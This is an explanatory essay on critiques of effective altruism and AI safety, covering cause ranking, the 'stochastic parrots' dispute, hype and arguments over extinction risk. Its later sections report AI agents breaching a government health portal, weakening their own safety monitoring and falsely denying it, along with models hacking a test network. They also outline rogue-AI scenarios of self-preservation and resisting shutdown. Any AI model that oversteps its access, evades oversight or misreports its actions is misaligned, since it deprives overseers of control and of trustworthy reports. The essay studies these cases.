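# Critiques of effective altruism and AI safety from technology ethics and critical theory

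## Effective altruism, AI safety and their critics

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began around 2009, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. During the 2010s, many of them came to think that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of money and careers. They helped build AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from highly capable AI. Technology ethicists and critical theorists have criticized both for about a decade, arguing that effective altruists and AI safety researchers neglect present injustice, serve wealthy donors and AI companies, and hold a questionable view of humanity and its future.

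### How effective altruists choose causes

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they think most effective. *Effective Altruism* (MacAskill and Pummer, 2020) defines the wider movement as the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and then trying to do it, without breaking moral constraints such as the duties not to lie, steal or harm. Utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right only if no available act would produce more well-being. MacAskill and Pummer deny that effective altruism is utilitarianism, because people can take up a project without believing that everybody must pursue it all the time.

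Effective altruists are committed to counting everyone's well-being equally, whatever their race, gender or nationality, and they provisionally treat well-being as the only good. They also aim for "cause neutrality", so they think a donor whose father died of cancer should not favour cancer research for that reason if the money would do more good elsewhere. Differences in cost-effectiveness can be very large. MacAskill and Pummer put the cost of preventing one malaria death with bednets at about $3,500, and the value the US government typically sets on a life at about $9.5 million, some 2,700 times as much.

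Broad problems such as malaria, factory farming or AI risk are what effective altruists call cause areas. To compare them, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours teaches three questions, set out in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*. How large is the problem (scale)? How few people and resources are already on it (neglectedness)? How easily could extra effort make headway (solvability, or tractability)? The answers multiply together, for a reason that is plain once one writes out the units:

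good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor is neglectedness. An extra $10,000 is a 1% increase for a field that spends $1 million a year, but a 0.01% increase for one that spends $100 million. The percentage matters because returns usually diminish, as the first people to work on a problem take the easy gains. 80,000 Hours estimates that if one of two problems of similar scale gets ten times the resources, progress on it will be roughly ten times harder. It says returns can instead increase in fields with fewer than about a hundred people.

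When outcomes are uncertain, effective altruists generally compare options by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a donor might choose between paying for a health programme that is sure to save 1,000 lives and paying for research that lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing all eight billion people by one in 100,000.

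- Health programme: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 lives
- Research: 1/100,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 lives

The research comes out ahead by a factor of 80, and would stay ahead until the reduction in risk fell to one in eight million. If the donor also counts people not yet born, the threshold drops much further. MacAskill and Pummer mention that Earth alone could host around 10 million billion people over the next billion years, in which case a reduction of one in ten trillion would match the health programme. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the conclusion depends on a guess. MacAskill and Pummer raise this difficulty themselves and answer that effective altruism does not presuppose this way of adding things up, since how to calculate expected goodness and how to weigh possible people are among the questions it aims to resolve.

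### How AI became a leading cause

Worry about AI is older than the effective altruism movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known account of the danger, *Superintelligence* (2014). Large-scale funding followed in 2016, when Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving) would make the subject a major priority. He put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, at 10% or more within 20 years. He judged the problem extremely important and highly neglected, though his main reservation had long been about its tractability.

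Karnofsky also acknowledged that automation might worsen inequality and employment, but said the funder was less likely to work on these harms because he thought they would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. Much of the later dispute is already present in this reasoning. A critic who cares about inequality can accept his description of these harms and still object to giving them lower priority.

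80,000 Hours reached a similar ranking in the same year. According to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, its scores made AI risk more than a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, which ranked lowest of its ten listed areas. The organisation has kept AI at or near the top ever since, and in April 2025 it turned to helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the ranking depends heavily on its assumptions. Without its views on AGI, existential risk, future generations and speculative bets, it says, factory farming and global health would move up, and global health might come first if concern for animals were dropped as well. But it adds that if AGI could arrive by 2030, AI would plausibly stay on top for the sake of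 people alive today. This weakens any criticism that treats AI safety as only a consequence of caring about the far future.

Members have moved in the same direction, though less far than the leading organisations. Pedersen and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization* that global health and poverty clearly ranked first in 2015, but that AI risk had reached a similar level by 2024. Of roughly 1,850 respondents, 35% called AI a top priority and 30% called global health one. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave about 37% to near-term human causes, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. Highly engaged respondents gave 39% to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among the less engaged. Critics who describe effective altruism as an AI movement are therefore more accurate about its core than about its membership as a whole.

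MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, observes that AI safety, which effective altruists have supported, now has institutions and momentum of its own, and that AI safety groups often displace effective altruist ones on university campuses. Objections to effective altruism therefore do not automatically apply to AI safety, or vice versa.

### AI safety, AI ethics and critical theory

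AI safety covers misuse, loss of human control and extinction, and people in the field disagree about how much else it should cover. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, date its formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, when researchers took up "alignment", the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The field grew out of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Bo and colleagues add that, in response to critics, the field has since widened to include technical governance and the safety of whole systems.

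AI ethics studies the harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, and who is responsible for them. It came out of older research on algorithms in society and grew once deployed systems began to do visible damage. Its two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, both started in 2018. Writers used to call AI safety "long-term" and AI ethics "near-term". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recommends dropping these labels because many experts expect the decisive advances in AI within a decade. Häggström, a mathematician sympathetic to AI safety, thinks the fields differ mostly in emphasis.

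AI safety and AI ethics papers seldom engage with each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers were classed as "radical confrontation", an approach more likely in ethics papers than in safety papers. The disengaged category includes narrow technical papers that never mention the other field as well as papers that deliberately ignore it, so the figure is better evidence of separation than of hostility.

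The philosopher Max Horkheimer named critical theory in 1937, when he was head of the Institute for Social Research, the home of the Frankfurt School. He contrasted "traditional" theory, which describes society as it stands, with critical theory, which examines how institutions and ideas sustain domination and aims to end it. Feminist, Black and decolonial thinkers have pursued the same aim from their own starting points, and the term here includes them. A critical theorist would ask who drew up a ranking of causes and which social arrangements it takes for granted.

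### Critics and defenders

The best-known critics are technology ethicists. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where the sociologist Alex Hanna directs research. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Meredith Whittaker, who once worked at Google and is now president of the messaging service Signal, has called AI existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", a phrase Häggström responds to. Bender and Hanna argue that companies oversell what their systems can do, and that people who predict doom help them do it. Whittaker focuses more on how few firms control the technology.

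A second group, made up of moral philosophers and critical theorists, criticizes effective altruism itself. In a 2015 review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, Amia Srinivasan complained that he left the deep sources of misery, such as trade rules, debt and exploited labour, largely unexamined. Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, objects to effective altruism's method. She thinks that trying to judge good works from an impartial, abstract standpoint distorts what is being measured. Her objection would stand even if AI proved as dangerous as safety researchers fear. In 2023 she, Carol Adams and Lori Gruen edited a volume in which many contributors write as advocates for animals, a cause that technology ethicists rarely raise.

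Scholars of race and colonialism ask whom the two movements mean by "humanity". Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, links the fear of superintelligence to a history of intelligence testing, eugenics and colonial rule, in which people equated intelligence with the right to dominate. *Whose Safety?* (2026) claims that the AI safety community itself has "deep ties to eugenics". Some critics, like Bender, think the machines are overrated, while others think they are powerful and resent who owns them, and the two positions lead to different policies.

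MacAskill and Ord remain the movement's principal defenders, and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is its standard book on existential risk. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, has answered the philosophical critics most persistently. He argues that anyone who rejects effective altruism must still explain how to help others well. The movement also has internal critics, including Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked on existential risk at Oxford. *Democratising Risk*, which she published with Luke Kemp in 2021, takes extinction seriously but faults the field for studying it through the assumptions of a small, unrepresentative group.

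### From 2016 to 2026

Critics have objected to AI safety for nearly as long as it has had funding. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016) that "hand-wringing" over superintelligence was a distraction from discrimination that engineers were already building into software. A superhuman machine might be the biggest risk for affluent white men, she wrote, but "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here." In October she and the lawyer Ryan Calo made the case to scientists in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), pointing out that hospitals and courts already used autonomous systems although researchers had no agreed method for assessing their lasting effects on people. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017)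 replied that such arguments, "however valid", missed what worried Bostrom.

In late 2020 Gebru, then at Google, finished a paper with Bender and two other co-authors on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned that the models used a lot of energy and absorbed prejudice from huge unsorted collections of text, and that readers would find meaning in the output of a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google staff off it. She left in December. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The paper appeared in March 2021 and became a founding text for critics of the industry.

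In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud, and effective altruists lost one of their largest donors. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No laboratory paused. The signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. They also cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, whose authors promptly objected that the letter focused on imagined minds and ignored what companies were doing to workers and the public.

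In the second text, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many critics took the company heads' signatures as grounds for suspicion, because they were selling the technology they warned about. Häggström records a surge of complaints after the two statements, including a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI already posed risks.

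*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) counts the proposed moratorium as common ground between AI safety and AI ethics. This overstates the agreement, since the "Stochastic Parrots" authors criticized the letter proposing it.

By September 2026, worry about human extinction from AI had spread beyond specialists. Nolan and Forlini cite a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic issued new warnings that month, while US officials opposed to regulation attacked effective altruism by name. The once-fringe idea that critics disputed had become a majority opinion, and they now shared a target with a government whose aims few of them support.

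### The charges

Evidence can, in principle, settle some of the criticisms. Others are about what people ought to value, and a third group is about who gets to decide. Several criticisms belong in more than one group. The charge about eugenics, for example, is partly a claim about history.

Charges about facts:

- AI catastrophe is a fantasy that rests on inflated accounts of what the systems can do.
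- Talk of extinction draws attention, money and law away from harms that AI systems already do.

Charges about values:

- AI safety researchers define safety by dangers to humanity in general, and so overlook the groups that AI already hurts most.
- Effective altruists relieve suffering within unjust institutions when they ought to help change them.
- Longtermists, who make positively influencing the far future a key moral priority, let possible people outweigh living ones.
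- Both movements inherit from eugenics a habit of ranking lives by intelligence, a lineage that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace through a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL.

Charges about power:

- A small and like-minded research community decides what counts as knowledge about AI risk and who counts as an expert.
- Wealthy donors set priorities that affect everyone, without democratic consent.
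- AI safety supplies the leading AI companies with staff and respectability, and so speeds up the race it warns against.

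## The charge that AI catastrophe is a fantasy

At a US Senate forum in late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the researchers and executives present for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI killing everyone. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90%. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna open with this scene and call such estimates "based in fantasy rather than data". Critics who say this usually have one or more of four claims in mind:

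- Language models produce fluent text without understanding it.
- AGI is too ill-defined to be a research goal or a danger.
- Marketing inflates what AI systems can do.
- People would have many chances to stop a rogue AI before it did great harm.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. Someone could think that the models understand nothing and still fear them. The point about stopping a rogue AI matters most to people who expect the machines to become powerful.

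### Understanding and ability

Bender starts by distinguishing the form of a word (its spelling and sound) from what people use it to mean. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she explains that speakers have trouble separating the two because they nearly always encounter them together. A language model records which pieces of words tend to go with which others in a huge collection of text. Bender and her co-authors chose the phrase "stochastic parrots" to stress that a model's output differs from text written by a person with something to communicate.

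Taken that way, the phrase is a claim about meaning, but many people also use it as a claim about ability. They expect a system that only rearranges word forms to fail at any task that needs more than familiar-sounding text. Bender and Hanna come close to this second claim when they write that sellers of "AI" credit it with things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity."

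Research mathematics is a hard test of the claim about ability, because a plausible but wrong proof is worthless. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI, 2026). *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved within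 six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

Working mathematicians describe the models similarly, with some reservations. Duminil-Copin (2026), in *Care for a little more AI?*, says that frontier models are far better than he is at many mathematical tasks, and that he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, finds them useful but says they need considerable supervision. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find the mistake and then reads it critically himself.

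Mathematicians disagree about the separate question of whether the models understand the mathematics. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, begins with William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, set out their objections in a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, has kept changing. The proofs therefore don't refute Bender's claim about meaning, but they do show that a lack of understanding would not rule out serious intellectual work.

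AI systems could be dangerous even if they lack understanding. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but they think flawed and not very intelligent systems could cause enormous numbers of deaths. They point out that the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* was only a set of trigger conditions on a tape.

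### An undefined goal

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres object to AGI on engineering grounds. They argue that engineers need a specification of a system's purpose and operating conditions to show that it is safe. In their view, AGI has no such specification because its builders want it to do everything for everyone, so nobody can test it properly and trying to build it is itself unsafe. They would prefer narrow systems with stated purposes.

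Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and writes that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. In her view, programs that predict protein shapes, play Go or generate text are separate and purpose-built, and a shared label makes them look like one thing that learns flexibly. She accepts that a system can generalize to data its developers held back, and that one type of algorithm can suit many kinds of training data, but she disagrees with researchers who want a single algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do.

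Her description fits Go programs and protein models but poorly describes current language models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did research tasks for the research group Epoch AI in November 2026 and broke into a simulated company network for the UK AI Security Institute in December. Because one system did both, "purpose-built" is a poor term for it, although it may still learn much less flexibly than a person.

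The vagueness of "AGI" is a problem for forecasts of when it will arrive, since two forecasters may be predicting different things. It is less of a reason to dismiss the risk of catastrophe, because evaluators can test whether a model can break into networks without first defining intelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't require AGI, through accidents and misuse such as help with biological weapons.

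Gebru and Torres's argument partly supports the safety researchers. If nobody can specify what a general system should do, nobody can certify that it will do it. Stuart Russell makes a similar point when he compares AI developers to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Both sides can agree that a general system would be unsafe while disagreeing about whether anybody is close to building one.

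### Hype

Bender and Hanna use "hype" to mean talking up a product until people feel they will miss out unless they buy it or invest in it early. They regard the "doomers", who predict extinction, and the "boosters", who promise abundance, as fundamentally alike, because both say that powerful AI is coming and that nobody can stop it. Bender also complains about "citations to the future", in which people excuse a system's present faults by pointing to what later versions will do. She says nobody excuses a new car's fuel consumption because later models will use less.

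Neither they nor Gebru had softened their position by late 2026. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, repeat the book's judgement that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or nonexistent. The notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), a November episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, call AI safety advocates "grifters". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru complains that technology executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent.

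Companies do profit from looking powerful, which is a good reason to distrust their claims about their own products, but those claims may still be true. Tests by organisations that don't sell models are better evidence, and two from late 2026 support different conclusions.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI had six recent models attempt tasks drawn from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's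 level at analysing a data centre. Bender and Hanna warn about this sort of gap between benchmark scores and real work.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to do original security research. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than intended.

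Marketing exaggerates what AI can do, but some of the advertised abilities are real. When Bender and Hanna finished their book in late 2024, a reader could reasonably suspect that most of these abilities would not hold up when tested. That suspicion is no longer reasonable for mathematics or computer security, though Epoch's results still support a milder form of it for office and research work. The complaint about citations to the future is also much weaker now, because the proofs and the break-ins have already happened.

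The same critics dispute how to interpret OpenAI's incidents. By mid-October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One agent breached an Australian government health data portal. In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI said this behavior could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

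Bender and colleagues recommend Eryk Salvaggio's essay "Models Don't Go Rogue". Gebru told WIRED that the idea of models going rogue is confused. "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" she asked, adding that when a bridge falls, people ask who built it to be so flimsy (quoted in Moskovitz, 2026).

Her point about responsibility is sound, and an AI can be dangerous without wicked intentions. But by comparing the agents to a weak bridge, she accepts that they can fail dangerously. The comparison also leaves out what made the monitoring cases unusual. Unlike a weak bridge, the agents interfered with attempts to monitor them. One can hold OpenAI responsible for its agents and still want to know why they do this and whether more capable ones will do it more.

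### Natural checkpoints

Richards and colleagues allow, for the sake of argument, that somebody may one day build a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost any intellectual task, and ask how it could wipe out humanity. They write that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the climate or habitat, and that none of these applies to AI at present. People supply its electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories and power stations. Building such an economy would take a long time, and people could reconsider at each major step.

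Steven Pinker's advice about a tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 Schmidt was himself warning of existential risk from AI, mainly from malicious use.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more developed version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They also distinguish intelligence from power, defined as the ability to change one's environment, and think people can limit an AI's power however intelligent it becomes. In their view, a system would have to prove reliable in minor work before anybody gave it important work, and its owners would restrict its permissions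 and monitor it, as they already do with other software.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, set out the argument like this:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, human control over the resources it needs, the creation of a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
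3. At any checkpoint they encounter, people have the opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by deciding well at these points.

They accept that there will be checkpoints, and regard the pause letter as an attempt to use one. In the second premise, they doubt the checkpoints that come after somebody has built a superintelligence. Such a system could make money on financial markets, win people over with persuasive messages, and hack into military networks. It could also copy itself to many places, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. The third premise assumes that people will recognize a dangerous system before deciding to build it, and will cooperate to stop it. But developers understand little of how their models work, new abilities have surprised them before, and competition gives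 them reasons to play down the risks.

Part of this reply is true by definition, since a machine that beats people at everything, including persuasion and hacking, will get past barriers that people put up. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that being better at planning does not by itself give a system money, machinery or permission to act. The evidence from 2026 is more useful because it concerns existing systems.

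The UK test weakens the idea that an AI gets only the access people choose to grant, because the models found their own way through a hardened network, though defended networks may prove much harder. The Australian breach also weakens Schmidt's assumption that people would notice, since it happened in June and the government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). But people did find these cases, and nothing irreversible had happened by then.

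Laboratories have shown slightly more restraint in deciding whether to build since Swoboda and colleagues wrote that none had joined the pause. Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. One company can evidently delay building a model on its own, but with little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

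The argument that AI depends on human industry has held up best. The proofs and break-ins do not bring a fully automated supply chain any closer. But while dependence gives a superintelligence a reason to keep people alive, that reason does not extend to leaving them in charge, and a permanent loss of control could also be an existential catastrophe. Richards and colleagues also mention that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, which they use to show that intelligence does not decide which species survive. The example also shows that extinction can happen as a side effect, without competition or intent.

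### Human frailty

A related argument puts the danger in people. Current AI does serious harm only when someone builds it carelessly, believes the hype, uses it maliciously or regulates it badly, and on this view the same would be true of any AI catastrophe. Gebru's remark about the bridge has the same spirit. In the reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues, it goes roughly as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, meaning the limits of people's knowledge, care and morals, alone or in organisations.
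2. If so, people can reduce the existential risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. If they can reduce the risk in this way and have reason to do it regardless, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

From these premises it follows that such scenarios deserve few resources.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that an AI catastrophe always requires human frailty. Researchers who never meet might each take reasonable steps that are dangerous in combination, and AI systems increasingly contribute to AI research. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate, or delegating research to machines without enough care, is also a frailty, but then every technological disaster involves frailty by definition, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

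The second premise assumes that people can overcome their frailties well enough. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts disagree so sharply about AI risk that at least one group must be badly wrong, which is itself a frailty that is hard to cure. The setup error in the UK test is a small example, because it happened in an organisation whose job is to test dangerous models carefully. People have improved most technologies by learning from accidents, but if superintelligence does pose an existential risk, they may get only one chance to respond correctly.

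They find the third premise plausible and object mainly to the fourth. Takeover scenarios can be worth studying even if there is good reason to train engineers and regulate companies. Studying them may be necessary to discover which weaknesses matter most, such as the temptation to give an agent broad permissions because it saves time. The observation that many protections against ordinary misuse also protect against worse things is still sensible.

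### A low bar for a large loss

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks critics apply the wrong standard of proof. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) defends the rule from safety engineering that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned the night before its 1986 launch that rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

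For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight. He treats that figure as an upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that could end the species. Applied to eight billion people, it still comes to an expected loss of 800 lives:

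1/10,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 800

Richards and colleagues call extinction by AI extremely unlikely but "not an impossibility". This is too vague to be reassuring by Price's standard, because a probability of one in a thousand is unlikely but still ten thousand times his limit.

Richards and colleagues compare the worry about AI catastrophe to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite result, so one remote possibility outweighs every other concern. They ask why people who really accepted this reasoning about AI would not stop all AI research now. Price grants that a rule about tiny probabilities could prohibit almost anything, but replies that the probabilities AI researchers give for disaster are far from tiny. His argument also requires only a finite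 loss, that of eight billion lives.

Its weak point is the source of the probabilities. Bender and Hanna say that no data support them, and the range of answers given in a single room, from 0 to 90%, suggests that they have a point. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject such estimates as a basis for policy, and prefer measures that make society more resilient whichever forecast is right. Price answers that risk managers often have to work with imprecise expert judgements, and that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials. That is true, but those engineers had designed the part and knew how it would fail, while nobody knows a superintelligence that well.

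Price does establish that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to set the danger aside, and that they need strong evidence. In Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru describes telling journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they ask how she knows, she answers that she is not the person they should be asking. In an ordinary scientific dispute she would be right, because whoever claims that something exists has to show it. Safety works differently because one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, which is also why criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution.

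Price's rule requires people to take the danger seriously, but leaves open how much to spend on it and which policy to adopt. Richards and colleagues want some research on extinction to continue, and object only to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### From capability to extinction

Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument that an AI could go rogue. It starts from the claim that developers cannot specify exactly what they want. A system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. AI systems then help build better ones, so capabilities grow quickly. When people try to correct the system, it resists, and by then it can outwit them.

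The mathematical proofs are evidence about only one of these steps, the growth of capability. A machine could settle every open problem in mathematics and never do anything except answer questions. OpenAI's monitoring cases are evidence about two others, specification and correction, because the agents did something their developers did not want and weakened the means of noticing it. But an agent that evades monitoring during a task does far less than one that pursues power for years, hides it, and defeats everyone who tries to stop it. The faults Epoch found, such as relying on first attempts, would hamper such a campaign. It is hard to say how long those faults will last, because within a few releases OpenAI's models went from never breaking the UK institute's network to breaking it in every completed run.

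People who agree about the present can still disagree about extinction. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had human coders check a sample. Among the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims, and seldom over current facts. Podcast guests are a narrow sample, and critics like Bender dispute the current facts, so the finding describes the argument among people who already take the technology seriously.

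Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the technique behind current AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, disagree about whether people could recover from a serious AI failure. They agree about the state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as they go, including personal AI assistants that filter out manipulation by other AIs, and expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Further proofs and benchmark records might change their views on how fast capabilities will arrive, but would do little to settle their disagreement about recovery.

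## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics who call AI catastrophe a fantasy often add that talk of extinction draws attention, money or lawmaking away from present harms. Present harms here are those that AI systems already cause or that follow directly from their current use. Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously also make this distraction argument, so proving that the danger is real would not refute it.

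### Versions of the argument

*Nature*'s editors published the best-known version of the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms in June 2023, about a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Their headline was "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues find two mechanisms in the editorial's argument. The first is that nations that hear of an all-powerful technology race to build it, which brings the companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion of risk, and other people lose their say. The editors dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering narratives". In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) called that phrase irresponsible coming from such an influential journal.

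Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) had made a similar complaint in March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, their response to the letter calling for a pause. They warned people against being distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They thought the letter ignored exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking synthetic media, but thought its fearmongering overshadowed them.

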